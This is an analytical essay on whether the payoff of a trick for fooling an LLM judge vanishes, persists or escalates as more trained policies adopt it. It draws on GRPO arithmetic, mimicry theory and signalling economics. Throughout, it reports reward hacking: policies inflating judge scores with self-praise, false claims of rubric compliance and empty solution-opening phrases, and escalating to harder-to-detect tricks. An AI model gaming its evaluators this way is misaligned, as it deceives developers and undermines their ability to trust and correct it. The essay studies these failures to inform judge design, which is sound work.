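# When many AI policies learn the same trick for fooling an LLM judge: does the payoff vanish, persist or escalate?

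## What LLM judges are, and what it means for a trick to spread

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An LLM judge is an LLM that scores, compares or ranks the outputs of other systems, most often other language models. Developers use LLM judges to choose between versions of a model, rank models on leaderboards, and provide the feedback used to train new models.

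A judge typically receives an output and a set of criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a grade, a ranking or a label, often with an explanation. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), explains that LLM judges are popular because older automatic measures miss qualities like coherence and creativity, and human graders are slow and expensive. LLM judges also agree with people fairly well, often more than 80% of the time according to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025). The remaining disagreement is partly systematic. Judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and assurances of the answer's own quality, and a system that learns from a judge can learn those preferences.

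*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of judging: pointwise, pairwise and listwise. A pointwise judge grades a single output, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks a whole set. These forms can disagree. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the 4 when it sees the two side by side. According to earlier work that *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews, pairwise judges are more likely to favor superficial traits such as length and tone, while pointwise judges are more easily fooled by text written to deceive them.

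A pointwise judge never sees the rivals of the output it grades, so the number of rivals using the same trick cannot affect the grade. That number can matter when the judge compares outputs in a pair or a list. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, had Gemini-2.5-Pro judge competing translations. It put 56% of pairs in the right order when it graded each translation alone and 70% when it saw the whole group. On a set full of idioms and slang, the figures were 51% and 89%. The translations were not written to fool the judge, so the result shows only that seeing rival outputs can change a judge's verdicts, and leaves open whether doing so would expose a trick.

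### Training on a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. When the program is a language model, researchers call it the policy. The policy writes answers to a prompt, an LLM judge grades them, and training makes well-graded answers more probable. In the simplest arrangement, which Zhao and colleagues study, the judge compares an answer with a reference solution and replies yes (one point) or no (zero). For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) presents this as a replacement for the yes-or-no check, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls it a standard way to train on tasks whose answers no program can verify.

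The usual training procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For every prompt, the policy writes a group of answers (64 in the original work, eight in some recent experiments), the judge grades them all, and GRPO compares each grade with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely, by an amount that depends on how spread out the grades are. An established alternative compares each grade with the reward predicted by a second network, which GRPO doesn't need. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using GRPO at scale, including one run of 10,400 steps.

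GRPO therefore depends on the differences between grades within a group, not their general level. An answer graded 0.9 is not reinforced if the other answers in its group also got 0.9. Yang and colleagues call the extreme case score saturation, where the judge gives every answer the same top grade and the policy has nothing left to learn from.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns more reward without getting better at the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites one definition that requires true performance to fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) requires only that true performance stay the same while the judge's bias raises the score. The weaker definition is more useful here because a trick can raise reward whether or not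 it lowers true performance.

For example, *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that, as it trained against a rubric, increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric, including when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt had asked for. The judge could still give such answers high grades. When the researchers had another language model regrade answers containing these claims, with instructions that warned of shortcuts, the average grade fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Late in training, all eight answers to a prompt received full credit in 41% of groups. Some of those answers may have deserved it, but the rubric score could no longer distinguish them from the others in their group.

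From here on, a trick means a feature of an output that raises the judge's score without raising the true quality, such as the claim of compliance. Researchers measure a judge's weakness by its false-positive rate, the share of wrong or empty outputs that it accepts as good. To tell whether a rising score reflects better quality, they need a gold check, a more trustworthy measure of quality that isn't used to train the policy. For mathematics, this can be a simple program that compares final answers. For essays or medical advice, it is often a stronger LLM judge, as in *Rubric Dropout*, and that judge may share some of the weaker one's blind spots.

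### Whose share?

"Many AI policies learn the same trick" can describe three quite different populations, and the share of trick users means something different in each.

One population is the set of samples that a single policy writes during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained on 32 prompts per step with eight answers to each, and a trick's share was the fraction of those 256 answers that used it. Samples compete directly because GRPO grades each one against the other answers to the same prompt. A trick has taken over when nearly all the samples use it. Zhao and colleagues came upon their subject when this happened to a policy they were training, which stopped solving problems and wrote only empty phrases of the sort that introduce a solution. The phrases were under 30 tokens (word fragments) long, and the judge kept accepting them.

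Separate policies that learn from the same judge make up another population. Lyu and colleagues trained the same small model dozens of times against seven judges, varying, among other things, how often the starting policy already produced each trick. Each run compared its answers only with one another, and the judge's weights, prompt and rules stayed the same throughout, so a trick that took over one run could not affect its payoff in the next. A trick's popularity among separate policies can affect its payoff only if something connects those policies. The obvious connection is an adaptive judge, one that people retrain or patch in response to what policies do. Shao and colleagues described a similar setup, a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs mixed with 10% older data.

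Deployed competitors, such as web pages ranked by a model or job applications screened by one, need not be in training. Places at the top are limited, so one competitor's gain is usually another's loss, and the judge may evaluate several competitors at once. A result about samples in a training batch may not apply to them.

### Frequency dependence

Biologists have long studied such payoffs as frequency-dependent selection. Under negative frequency dependence, a variant does worse relative to the alternatives as it becomes more common, and under positive frequency dependence it does better. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* (Christie and McNickle, 2023) gives an example of the negative kind that involves deception. Some orchids offer no nectar and come in yellow and purple. Pollinators learn to associate a colour with the missing nectar, so the more common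 colour loses more visits. Warning colours show the positive kind, because predators more easily remember a pattern they meet often. The closest parallel to a trick for fooling a judge is Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless animal copies the warning signal of a defended one.

A variant can keep spreading even as its payoff falls. Christie and McNickle point out that a variant that does better than the other at every frequency will drive it out, even if the advantage shrinks along the way. The two can coexist only if their payoff curves cross. Likewise, the spread of a trick is limited only if, at some share of users, policies that don't use it start to do as well as those that do.

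It is also easy to mistake other effects for frequency dependence. Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, argues that biologists often confuse being rare with being new. A new influenza strain spreads because few people are immune to it, and declines once many are. This would happen whether or not other strains were circulating, so it does not depend on the strain's share among them. Brisson proposes setting the frequencies directly and checking whether the payoff changes with them.

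This warning applies to judges. Suppose a trick spreads, and developers notice and patch the judge. The payoff then drops as much for a lone user as for many. The trick's popularity may have prompted the patch, but the judge does not score a trick lower because it is common. Separating the two explanations takes one experiment that varies the trick's share while the judge stays fixed, and another that changes the judge while the share stays fixed. The absolute number of users complicates this further, because a developer may react to a thousand complaints whether they concern 1% of outputs or half of them.

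### Three payoffs, three outcomes

"Payoff" can also mean three things. The raw payoff is the score or acceptance rate that the judge gives to outputs with the trick. The relative payoff is how far those outputs score above the average of their comparison population. The incentive is the difference, at a given share, between what a policy that uses the trick gets and what one that doesn't use it gets.

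Wang, Hao and colleagues built an artificial judge that illustrates the distinction. In their main experiments, it adds 0.5 to an ordinary grade whenever it detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Suppose eight answers all deserve 0.4. If one praises itself, it gets 0.9, about 0.44 above the group average. If seven do, each still gets 0.9, but that is only 0.06 above the average. If all eight do, they all score the average. The raw payoff is unchanged, while the relative payoff has fallen to zero. The incentive is still 0.5, because an answer without self-praise would still score 0.4. (These are differences in grades before GRPO adjusts for how spread out the grades are.) The researchers designed the bonus so that it does not depend on how many answers use the trick, and a real judge might behave differently.

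Whether a payoff "vanishes", "persists" or "escalates" as the share grows therefore depends on which payoff is meant:

| | Vanishes | Persists | Escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw payoff | The judge scores the output no higher than it would without the trick | The judge goes on giving the trick about the same score | Scores climb further as users find versions that the judge likes better |
| Relative payoff | Users score no higher than the population average | Users stay above the average | A new version opens a fresh gap over those who use the old one |
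| Incentive | Abstainers of equal quality do as well as users, or better | Giving up the trick still costs something | Abstaining costs more than before, and so may using only the mild version |

Escalation can mean that policies push the same trick harder, with more self-praise or padding, that they drop it for a stronger one, or that they move to tricks that are harder to detect, even if these earn no more per use. In some of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the trick that caught on first later gave way to another that the judge accepted more often. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues arrange reward hacks in a similar progression, from surface features such as length, to fabricated reasoning, to manipulation of the judge, and finally to tampering with the tests or tools around it. They expect policies to move through these stages as they become more capable. The classification alone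 cannot establish that, and it offers little evidence on whether the spread of a trick, rather than growing capability, drives the progression.

The question is what happens to each of these payoffs, in each population, as a trick's share rises from almost none to almost all, and whether the answer changes when the judge can change. The evidence includes biologists' and economists' models of mimicry and of signals that lose their value, and predictions from the arithmetic of GRPO for a judge that never changes. Experimenters have varied the share of deceivers that animals and people face. AI researchers have trained policies against both fixed and changing judges, tested whether a trick that fools one judge fools others, and varied how many competitors use a trick. Hiring, peer review and leaderboards provide field data, but nobody controls the shares there, and the judges may change while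 the trick is spreading.

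## Models of mimicry and of signals that lose their value

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless mimic shares the warning signal of a defended animal, called the model species, and predators often cannot tell the two apart. Each mimic that a predator eats without harm gives it less reason to avoid the signal, so mimics weaken the protection they depend on.

An LLM judge faces a similar problem when good and poor answers share a feature such as a confident tone. The good answers correspond to the model species, the poor ones to the mimics, and a low grade to an attack. Biologists and economists developed their theories for other receivers, so applying them to judges is an inference, and it works better for some parts of the theories than for others.

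### The attack threshold

Suppose that a fraction *m* of the animals carrying the signal are mimics. Eating a mimic gains the predator *b*, attacking a member of the model species costs it *c*, and leaving the animal alone changes nothing. On average, an attack yields

*mb* − (1 − *m*)*c*,

which is positive when *m* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 0.8, so the predator should avoid the signal until mimics outnumber the model species by more than four to one. If the defence is milder and *c* is only 1, it should start attacking once mimics are in the majority.

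When the predator cannot tell mimics from models at all, protection is all or nothing. A mimic is as safe at *m* = 0.7 as at *m* = 0.01, but loses all protection just past *m* = 0.8. An experimenter who raised *m* from 10% to 60% would see no change in protection and might wrongly conclude that the payoff does not depend on frequency.

Protection falls more gradually if the predator can see some difference. Suppose mimics look slightly wrong on average, but both they and the animals they copy vary, so their appearances overlap. The predator then does best to attack any animal that looks wrong enough, and to tolerate less difference as mimics become more common. *Molecular crypsis by pathogenic fungi using human factor H. A numerical model* applies this reasoning to the immune system, which must tell the body's own cells from fungi that disguise themselves with a human protein. The best cut-off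 balances two errors, attacking a host cell and sparing a fungus, each weighted by how often the immune system meets that kind of cell.

Those weights can also include the stakes *b* and *c*. If two bell curves have averages one standard deviation apart, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 4 as before, the best cut-off spares about 99% of mimics when *m* is 0.2, 81% when it is 0.5, 31% when it is 0.8 and 9% when it is 0.9. The payoff starts to fall long before *m* reaches the old threshold, and a little of it remains beyond that point.

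The same calculation shows one way that crowding among mimics can lead to escalation. Suppose a rare, cruder mimic differs from the model species by two standard deviations instead of one. At *m* = 0.2, the predator attacks it about 10% of the time and the ordinary mimic 1% of the time. At *m* = 0.5, those rates rise to 55% and 19%. The better copy's advantage grows from 9 percentage points to 36, so crowding favours closer imitation even as it lowers the payoff of imitating at all. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested a related idea, the relaxed selection hypothesis, which holds that crude mimics can survive when attacking the model species would do the predator a lot of harm relative to the value of a meal. By the same logic, a judge that hardly ever risks rejecting a confident answer would let through even clumsy imitations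 of confidence.

The threshold applies to *m*, the mimics' share of the animals that carry the signal. The share of harmless animals that have become mimics is a different number, and it is closer to what "share" means for a trick. Suppose there are 100 defended animals and 300 harmless ones. If every harmless animal becomes a mimic, *m* reaches only 0.75, and the predator should still avoid the signal. With 1,000 harmless animals, the predator should begin to attack when 40% of them have become mimics. A trick could therefore take over completely and keep its payoff if enough good answers have the same feature.

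Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, distinguish mimicry from a simple advantage of being rare mainly by which ratio determines the payoff. Some female damselflies look like males, perhaps to avoid time-consuming matings. If they succeed by deceiving males, their payoff depends on their number relative to real males. If males simply learn to look for whichever female form is most common, the payoff depends on the ratio between the female forms, and the resemblance to males is irrelevant. Both explanations predict that a form does worse as it becomes more common (negative frequency dependence), so observing this cannot establish which is right.

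### Relative and absolute numbers

The threshold formula depends only on the ratio of mimics to defended animals, so it predicts that ten mimics among ten defended animals will fare as well as a thousand among a thousand. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (Honma, Takakura and Nishida, 2008) simulates a predator for which this prediction fails.

Their predator keeps an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the food value of prey that carry the signal. Each meal moves the estimate towards the value of the prey just eaten, which is 0.2 for the model species and, in many runs, 0.8 for the mimic. Between meals the predator slowly forgets, and the estimate drifts back towards 1. It attacks only if the estimate is at least as high as the average value of the other prey available. The researchers simulated 5,000 such predators for 1,000 time steps under each set of conditions.

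When other prey as good as the mimic was plentiful, adding mimics did not increase the risk to the model species. That risk depended more on the absolute density of the model species than on its ratio to the mimics. A predator whose aversion had faded would try the prey again, and the more common the model species was, the sooner the predator would have another bad experience. It would then avoid the prey for a long time, which protected the mimics too. When other prey was very scarce, mimics did harm the model species, as the classical theory predicts.

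The formula can accommodate most of this if *b* is the gain from eating a mimic over what the predator would otherwise have eaten. Once the alternatives are as good as the mimic, *b* is zero and the threshold rises to 1. The predator then has no reason to attack prey that carry the signal, however many of them are mimics. Similarly, an employer with plenty of good applicants who lack a suspect feature would lose little by skipping everyone who has it, since the feature acts as a signal that repels. The effect of a trick's share may thus depend on the available alternatives, and a study that varied only the share would miss this.

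Honma and colleagues also point out that mimicry experiments usually keep the total number of prey constant, so each added mimic replaces a member of the defended species it imitates. Attacks then increase, but the cause could be either the extra mimics or the loss of defended prey. When the researchers kept the number of prey constant in their simulation, attacks rose even under conditions in which mimics alone did no harm. Training on a fixed group of eight answers has the same constraint, because an answer that uses the trick replaces one that does not. A leaderboard or a pile of job applications can grow, so a new entry need not replace an old one.

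In Müllerian mimicry, by contrast, a signal protects each animal better as more prey carry it. Every species that shares the signal is defended, and together they split the losses that occur while predators learn to avoid them. In Müller's original theory, predators kill a fixed number of prey while learning. If that number is 50, it is half of a population of 100 but only 5% of a population of 1,000. Carrying a common signal is therefore safer than carrying a rare one, so selection pushes species towards the same pattern.

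Biologists disagree about what happens when a weakly defended species copies a strongly defended one. *The Impact of Detoxification Costs and Predation Risk on Foraging* (Halpin, Skelhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports that experiments have found both benefit and harm to the better-defended species. In a simulation by Honma and colleagues, the copying did harm only when predators had so little else to eat that even unpleasant prey was worth eating.

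A feature that accompanies good answers, such as clearly laid out working, is the Müllerian case. The more good answers have it, the more reason a judge or its developer has to trust it. The feature isn't a trick while it accompanies good answers, but policies can later exploit that trust by adding it to bad ones.

### Dilution by Bayes' rule

The attack threshold describes what a receiver should do, and Bayes' rule describes what the receiver should believe. The rule gives the probability of a cause after one has seen its effect, and it shows step by step how a signal loses its value.

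Suppose that 20% of a population are good types, all of whom show a signal. Of the remaining 80%, a share *p* fake it. The chance that someone who shows the signal is good is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*p*).

If the receiver rates everyone by the chance that they are good, the average rating in the population stays at 0.2 whatever *p* is, because faking moves credit around without creating more good types. Anyone who lacks the signal must be bad and gets a rating of zero. All three payoffs of the signal follow from that:

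| Share of bad types who fake | Rating with the signal (raw payoff) | Advantage over the population average (relative payoff) | Advantage over an abstainer (incentive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The first fakers lower the rating the most. When a tenth of the bad types fake the signal, they are only 8% of the population but 29% of those who show it. Later fakers hardly change the rating because it has already fallen most of the way.

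In the last row, where *p* is 1, the signal no longer raises anyone above the average, and the receiver learns nothing from it. Senders still have to use it, because anyone who gave it up would fall from 0.2 to zero. (Nobody abstains when *p* is 1, so the row's final figure is the value that the incentive approaches as *p* gets close to 1.) Cover letters may be in this position now that anyone can generate a polished one.

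Many receivers, however, can only accept or reject, so the payoff from faking drops all at once. A receiver that loses as much by accepting a bad type as it gains by accepting a good one should accept people with the signal while at least half of them are good, which holds until *p* reaches 0.25. Fakers are always accepted up to that point, after which the receiver rejects everyone. The predator in the earlier example loses four times as much by attacking a defended animal as it gains by attacking a mimic, so in this population it would still avoid the signal when nearly every bad type was faking it. How fast the payoff falls thus depends as much on what the receiver stands to lose as on the number of deceivers.

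### Why some faking persists

The dilution example treats *p* as given. If faking has a downside for the faker and receivers respond to faking, *p* can settle at an intermediate level. In this outcome, which game theorists call a hybrid equilibrium, good types always signal, bad types signal some of the time, and receivers accept the signal some of the time.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, describe a model in which males signal their quality to females. Any male gets a payoff of 2 from mating and 1 from not mating. A female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 from refusing. Sending the signal reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 0.25 and a low-quality male's by 0.5. At the hybrid equilibrium, a third of low-quality males send the signal, and females accept males who signal half the time.

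Neither side can then do better by changing its behaviour. The figures imply that a quarter of the males are high quality, so when a third of the others fake, half of the signals are honest. A female who accepts a signal gets 1 on average, the same as if she refuses. A low-quality male who signals has a one-half chance of gaining 1 but loses a half by signalling, so he breaks even on average. If more males faked, females would do better to refuse every signal, and fakers would lose out. If fewer did, females would accept every signal, and faking would become worthwhile again.

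Fakers still win half their attempts, but they have no incentive to fake. High-quality males, who give up less to send the signal, are a quarter better off for sending it.

When low-quality males lose less by faking, females trust the signal less, but the share of fakers stays the same. Suppose a low-quality male lost 0.01 by signaling and a high-quality male lost even less. The low-quality male would break even when females accepted 1% of signals. The share of fakers would stay at one third, because that is the share at which females are indifferent between accepting and rejecting a signal. If low-quality males lost nothing by faking, they would all fake if there were any chance of acceptance, and females would have to ignore the signal. That case is the worrying one for LLM judges, since a policy loses almost nothing by adding a sentence of self-praise.

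An equilibrium that exists in theory may never arise in practice. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) examined this in a game between a parent and a child who is either needy or healthy. The child can beg, which does it some harm, and the parent decides whether to give it food. A hybrid equilibrium requires that the parent wants to feed only a needy child, that begging does too little harm to deter a healthy child, and that the parent would keep the food if it knew nothing about the child's condition.

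Under those conditions, each side keeps adapting to the other. If only needy children beg, parents should feed those who do. Healthy children then gain by begging, parents respond by feeding nobody, and begging becomes wasted effort. In the simplest version, the populations circle around the equilibrium without ever reaching it. The measured payoff of begging could therefore be rising at one moment and falling at another, even though the rules had not changed.

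The researchers generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which complete honesty was possible and 1,000 in which the hybrid was, and started each version from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions where complete honesty was possible, it evolved from hardly any of the starting populations. The hybrid evolved much more often, especially when signaling reduced the sender's payoff by a small but not negligible amount. *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner) reached a similar conclusion about a well-known economic theory in which workers prove their ability by getting an education: full separation of able from less able workers was unlikely to emerge, while partly informative mixtures were important.

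These results suggest that partial deception is the normal outcome where receivers adapt. However, they come from simulations that draw costs and benefits at random, and costs and benefits in nature or in a training run may not be distributed that way. The third condition also matters for judges, because a judge that accepts most answers by default has little need for the signal, and nothing in this theory would then limit the share of fakers.

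### The dispute over costly signals

An older explanation for why signals stay honest is that they burden the signaller. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is reliable because it is a handicap that only a strong male could survive. This idea, known as the Handicap Principle, gained wide acceptance after Alan Grafen published mathematical support for it in 1990.

The cost needed to keep a signal honest may be so high that both sides would be better off without the signal, according to a finding by the biologist Carl Bergstrom and colleagues described in Quanta Magazine (2013). *Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) offers partial honesty as an alternative that does not need such costs.

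Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, go further and argue that biologists misread Grafen. In his theory, signals are honest because increasing them costs a weak male more than a strong one. The strong male signals efficiently rather than wastefully. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, support this with a general solution for a broad class of signalling games. The cost of an honest signal at equilibrium can be positive, zero or negative, and does not affect whether honesty is stable. Stability depends on the trade-off a signaller would face if it sent a different signal.

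In the mating example, acceptance is worth 1 to a male. If a low-quality male lost 1.2 by faking the signal and a high-quality male lost nothing by sending it, only high-quality males would signal, so no male would incur a loss. If every male lost 0.9 by signalling, the loss would be large, but both kinds would still gain overall by signalling whenever females accepted the signal.

For LLM judges, this suggests looking at how much harder it is to add a feature to a poor answer than to a good one. The sentence "I have checked this carefully" is equally easy to add to a right or a wrong answer, whereas a proof that a program can verify is easy to include only if one exists. Demanding longer answers would make every answer harder to produce, but it would help separate good from bad only if good answers were easier to extend. Most tricks are about as easy to add to poor answers as to good ones,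 so theories of honest signalling give little reason to expect them to stay rare.

### Giving a signal less weight than it deserves

In the models so far, the receiver either trusts a signal or ignores it. Most judges instead give a feature partial weight in the score. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik studied how much weight a feature should get when people adjust their behaviour to that weight.

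*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were watching, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can inflate that action. A high test score, for example, may come from a capable student or from one with a good coach. As the stakes rise, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Showing the score to more observers can therefore make it less informative for those who already used it. Similarly, if several companies began to train against a judge that one company had used only for evaluation, that company's measurements might become less informative.

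Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, then ask what the receiver should do about it. Write *q* for a website's true quality, *g* for its owner's skill at gaming search engines, and *β* for the weight that the search engine puts on what it observes. Owners inflate the observed figure in proportion to the weight, so the search engine sees

*x* = *q* + *βg*.

It scores the site as *βx* plus a constant that corrects for the average amount of gaming. If *q* and *g* are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error of the score is

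(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴.

The first part is the error from paying too little attention to quality, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming. A higher weight reduces the first error and increases the second.

A naive designer studies data from before anyone games *x*, finds that *x* matches quality perfectly, and sets the weight to 1. Once owners respond, the error is 1, as bad as ignoring *x*. A designer who notices can re-estimate the relationship from the new data, change the weight, wait for owners to respond, and repeat. This process can settle at a weight of about 0.68, where re-estimating no longer changes it, and the error falls to 0.32. The best weight is even lower, at about 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

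A designer has to commit to that lower weight. Under it, gaming declines and the data become more reliable, so a fresh estimate would give a weight of 0.74. Adopting that weight would bring the gaming back, so the designer has to keep using less of the information than seems justified. In this example, commitment improves on repeated adjustment by only about 9%, and most of the benefit comes from not being naive. The gain from commitment can be much larger when the best gamers tend to have the lowest quality.

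The three designers have rough counterparts among developers of LLM judges. The naive designer is like a developer who trains a judge on answers written before any policy was optimizing against it, and never retrains it. The designer who adjusts repeatedly is like a developer who keeps retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers. A developer who commits would decide in advance to give little weight to features such as length or confidence, even if these still predicted quality in the developer's data.

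Whether that would work depends on how the policy responds. In the economists' theory, gaming takes more effort the more one does of it, so halving the weight halves the gaming. But a policy can add a sentence with almost no effort, so it may adopt the trick in full for any reward at all. As the effort of gaming approaches zero, the best weight in the theory does too, which means ignoring the feature. GRPO also adjusts for the spread of grades, so when the trick is the only difference between eight answers, a smaller bonus may not weaken the push towards it.

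Giving a feature less weight can help even if people keep gaming it. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) describes a setting in which giving less weight to a feature that merely correlates with quality leaves gaming unchanged, but makes people compete harder on features that reflect quality directly, where better candidates have an advantage. Similarly, if an LLM judge gave fewer points for tone, more of the score would depend on being right.

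In Frankel and Kartik's theory, gaming loses information only because people differ in how much of it they do, so a trick need not do the most damage when everyone uses it. If everyone inflated *x* by the same amount, the ranking would stay correct. The artificial judge of Wang, Hao and colleagues, which gives a fixed bonus for self-praise, works this way. When all eight answers praise themselves, their order is the same as it would be without the bonus, and the bonus distorts comparisons most when half the answers have it. In the dilution example, however, universal faking leaves the receiver with no information. The difference is whether the trick is added to the evidence of quality, as when a correct solution is padded, or replaces it, as when the judge accepts an empty phrase instead of a solution.

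### An LLM judge in the predator's place

In all these models, deceivers lose their payoff because the receiver has a reason to change its behavior and does so. A predator that eats something poisonous, for example, suffers and then behaves differently. A fixed judge, by contrast, is not harmed by a wrong grade and cannot learn from one.

*From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) shows how much depends on the penalty for errors. The experiments used Avida, software in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete. Half of the prey programs were poisonous, a quarter were safe, and a quarter were safe but could evolve to look like another kind. A predator that ate a poisonous program lost part of its stored food. The researchers varied the loss from 1% to 100% and ran each version 30 times, for about 4,200 generations.

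Predators seldom evolved to avoid poisonous prey when the loss was below about 20%, but nearly always did when it was higher. Potential mimics developed a clear preference for looking poisonous only at the higher levels, where predators had begun to respond to that appearance. Predators would probably have benefited from being choosy at lower levels too, but the pressure on them was too weak for this to evolve. Faking a signal gains nothing until receivers lose enough from their mistakes to start attending to it.

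This link does not hold for LLM judges. They respond to confidence and length because of how their developers trained them, not because ignoring these features led to losses, and they keep responding after the features stop being informative. Suppose a judge learned from data in which a tenth of poor answers faked a signal, and the right rating for answers with the signal was 0.71. If every poor answer came to fake it, the right rating would fall to 0.2, but a fixed judge that grades answers one at a time would still give 0.71. The attack threshold does not apply to such a judge either.

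The developer is the one harmed, because it ends up with a worse policy. It may therefore be better to put the developer in the predator's place and treat the judge as the predator's eyes. Then *c* is what the developer loses when a stricter judge rejects good answers that have the suspect feature, and *b* is the benefit of catching a poor one. This version of the model predicts which tricks should last. No good answer consists solely of an empty opening phrase like those that Zhao and colleagues found, so the developer loses nothing by rejecting such answers. The threshold is zero, and a developer should act on the first one it notices. Many good answers are long and confident, which makes *c* high, so developers may reasonably tolerate a good deal of padding and bluster before they penalize either.

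That prediction assumes that developers find out about the trick. A predator learns about its mistake within minutes from how its stomach reacts to the prey, but a developer without a gold check sees only rising scores. Such a developer responds no more than the judge does, so a trick can pass any threshold without consequences.

Even an adaptive judge differs from a predator once the deception becomes rare. When mimics are rare, a predator that keeps sampling will meet mostly defended animals, regain its aversion and avoid the remaining mimics again. A rule that rejects empty phrases stays in force after policies stop using them, so the trick's payoff does not recover with rarity. Judges that developers continually retrain on recent answers may behave more like predators. Once a trick has disappeared from the training data, such a judge could lose the ability to detect it, and the trick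 would work for the next policy that tried it.

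## What the arithmetic of training predicts when the judge never changes

If developers don't change the judge, only the policy changes during training. The policy's update rule then determines much of what happens to a trick, and simple versions of that rule can be solved exactly.

### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theorists use the replicator equation to describe how competing types spread through a population. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write it as

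dπ(*a*)/d*t* = π(*a*) [*u*(*a*) − *ū*],

where π(*a*) is the share of type *a*, *u*(*a*) is its payoff and *ū* is the average payoff in the population. A type spreads if it does better than the average and declines if it does worse.

Suppose that a judge grades outputs one at a time, accepting a fraction *f* of those with a trick and a fraction *h* of plain ones. If the trick's share is *p*, the average acceptance rate is *pf* + (1 − *p*)*h*. Subtracting this from *f* gives the trick's relative payoff, (1 − *p*)(*f* − *h*), and the equation becomes

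d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*f* − *h*).

The trick grows only while the judge accepts it more often than the average output. If the judge accepts 60% of outputs that use the trick (*f* = 0.6) and 20% of plain answers (*h* = 0.2), the trick's relative payoff is 0.4 when it is rare, 0.2 when half of the outputs use it and 0.04 when 90% do. Growth slows but never reverses, because the incentive to use the trick, *f* − *h*, stays at 0.4. On easier prompts, where the judge accepts 75% of plain answers, the same trick would die out.

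A trick can also lose its payoff because plain answers get better. If training teaches the policy to solve more problems, *h* rises, and the trick stops spreading once *h* reaches *f*. The trick takes over only if it does so before that point, which is most likely when the policy already writes the trick often and learns the real task slowly.

A trick that the judge accepts only slightly more often than the average output may not take over in a run of limited length. In one run, Lyu and colleagues expected that disguising the answer as a system message would take over first, based on how often the policy wrote this trick and how often the judge accepted it. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's outputs as a whole. The trick did not become more common during the run, and a different one took over.

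### Why rare tricks start slowly

A language model gives every possible continuation a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, adjust the scores in the direction that raises the average reward. In the simplest case, where every output has its own score, Hennes and colleagues show that the score of output *a* changes in proportion to

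π(*a*) [*u*(*a*) − *ū*].

Under the replicator equation, the score would change in proportion to the bracket alone. The extra factor π(*a*) means that a policy learns slowly about outputs it rarely writes. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same formula for training a weighted mixture of policies, and notes that a modified method, natural gradient ascent, would give the replicator equation exactly.

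With only two kinds of output, tricks and plain answers, the formula gives

d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)²(*f* − *h*).

Under policy-gradient training, the trick still grows exactly when *f* exceeds *h*, but at 2*p*(1 − *p*) times the replicator equation's speed, or about 2% of that speed when the trick's share *p* is 1%. At the same learning rate, a trick that starts at 1% of outputs takes about 12 times as long to reach half of them as the replicator equation predicts, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 73 times as long. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% makes the wait about 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation and about nine times as long under policy-gradient training.

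The delay occurs because a policy learns only from the outputs it samples, so a rare trick gets few updates. Training could compensate by weighting each output in inverse proportion to its probability. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this weighting cancels out in the standard update. It remains in an alternative update that follows the replicator equation more closely but is noisier.

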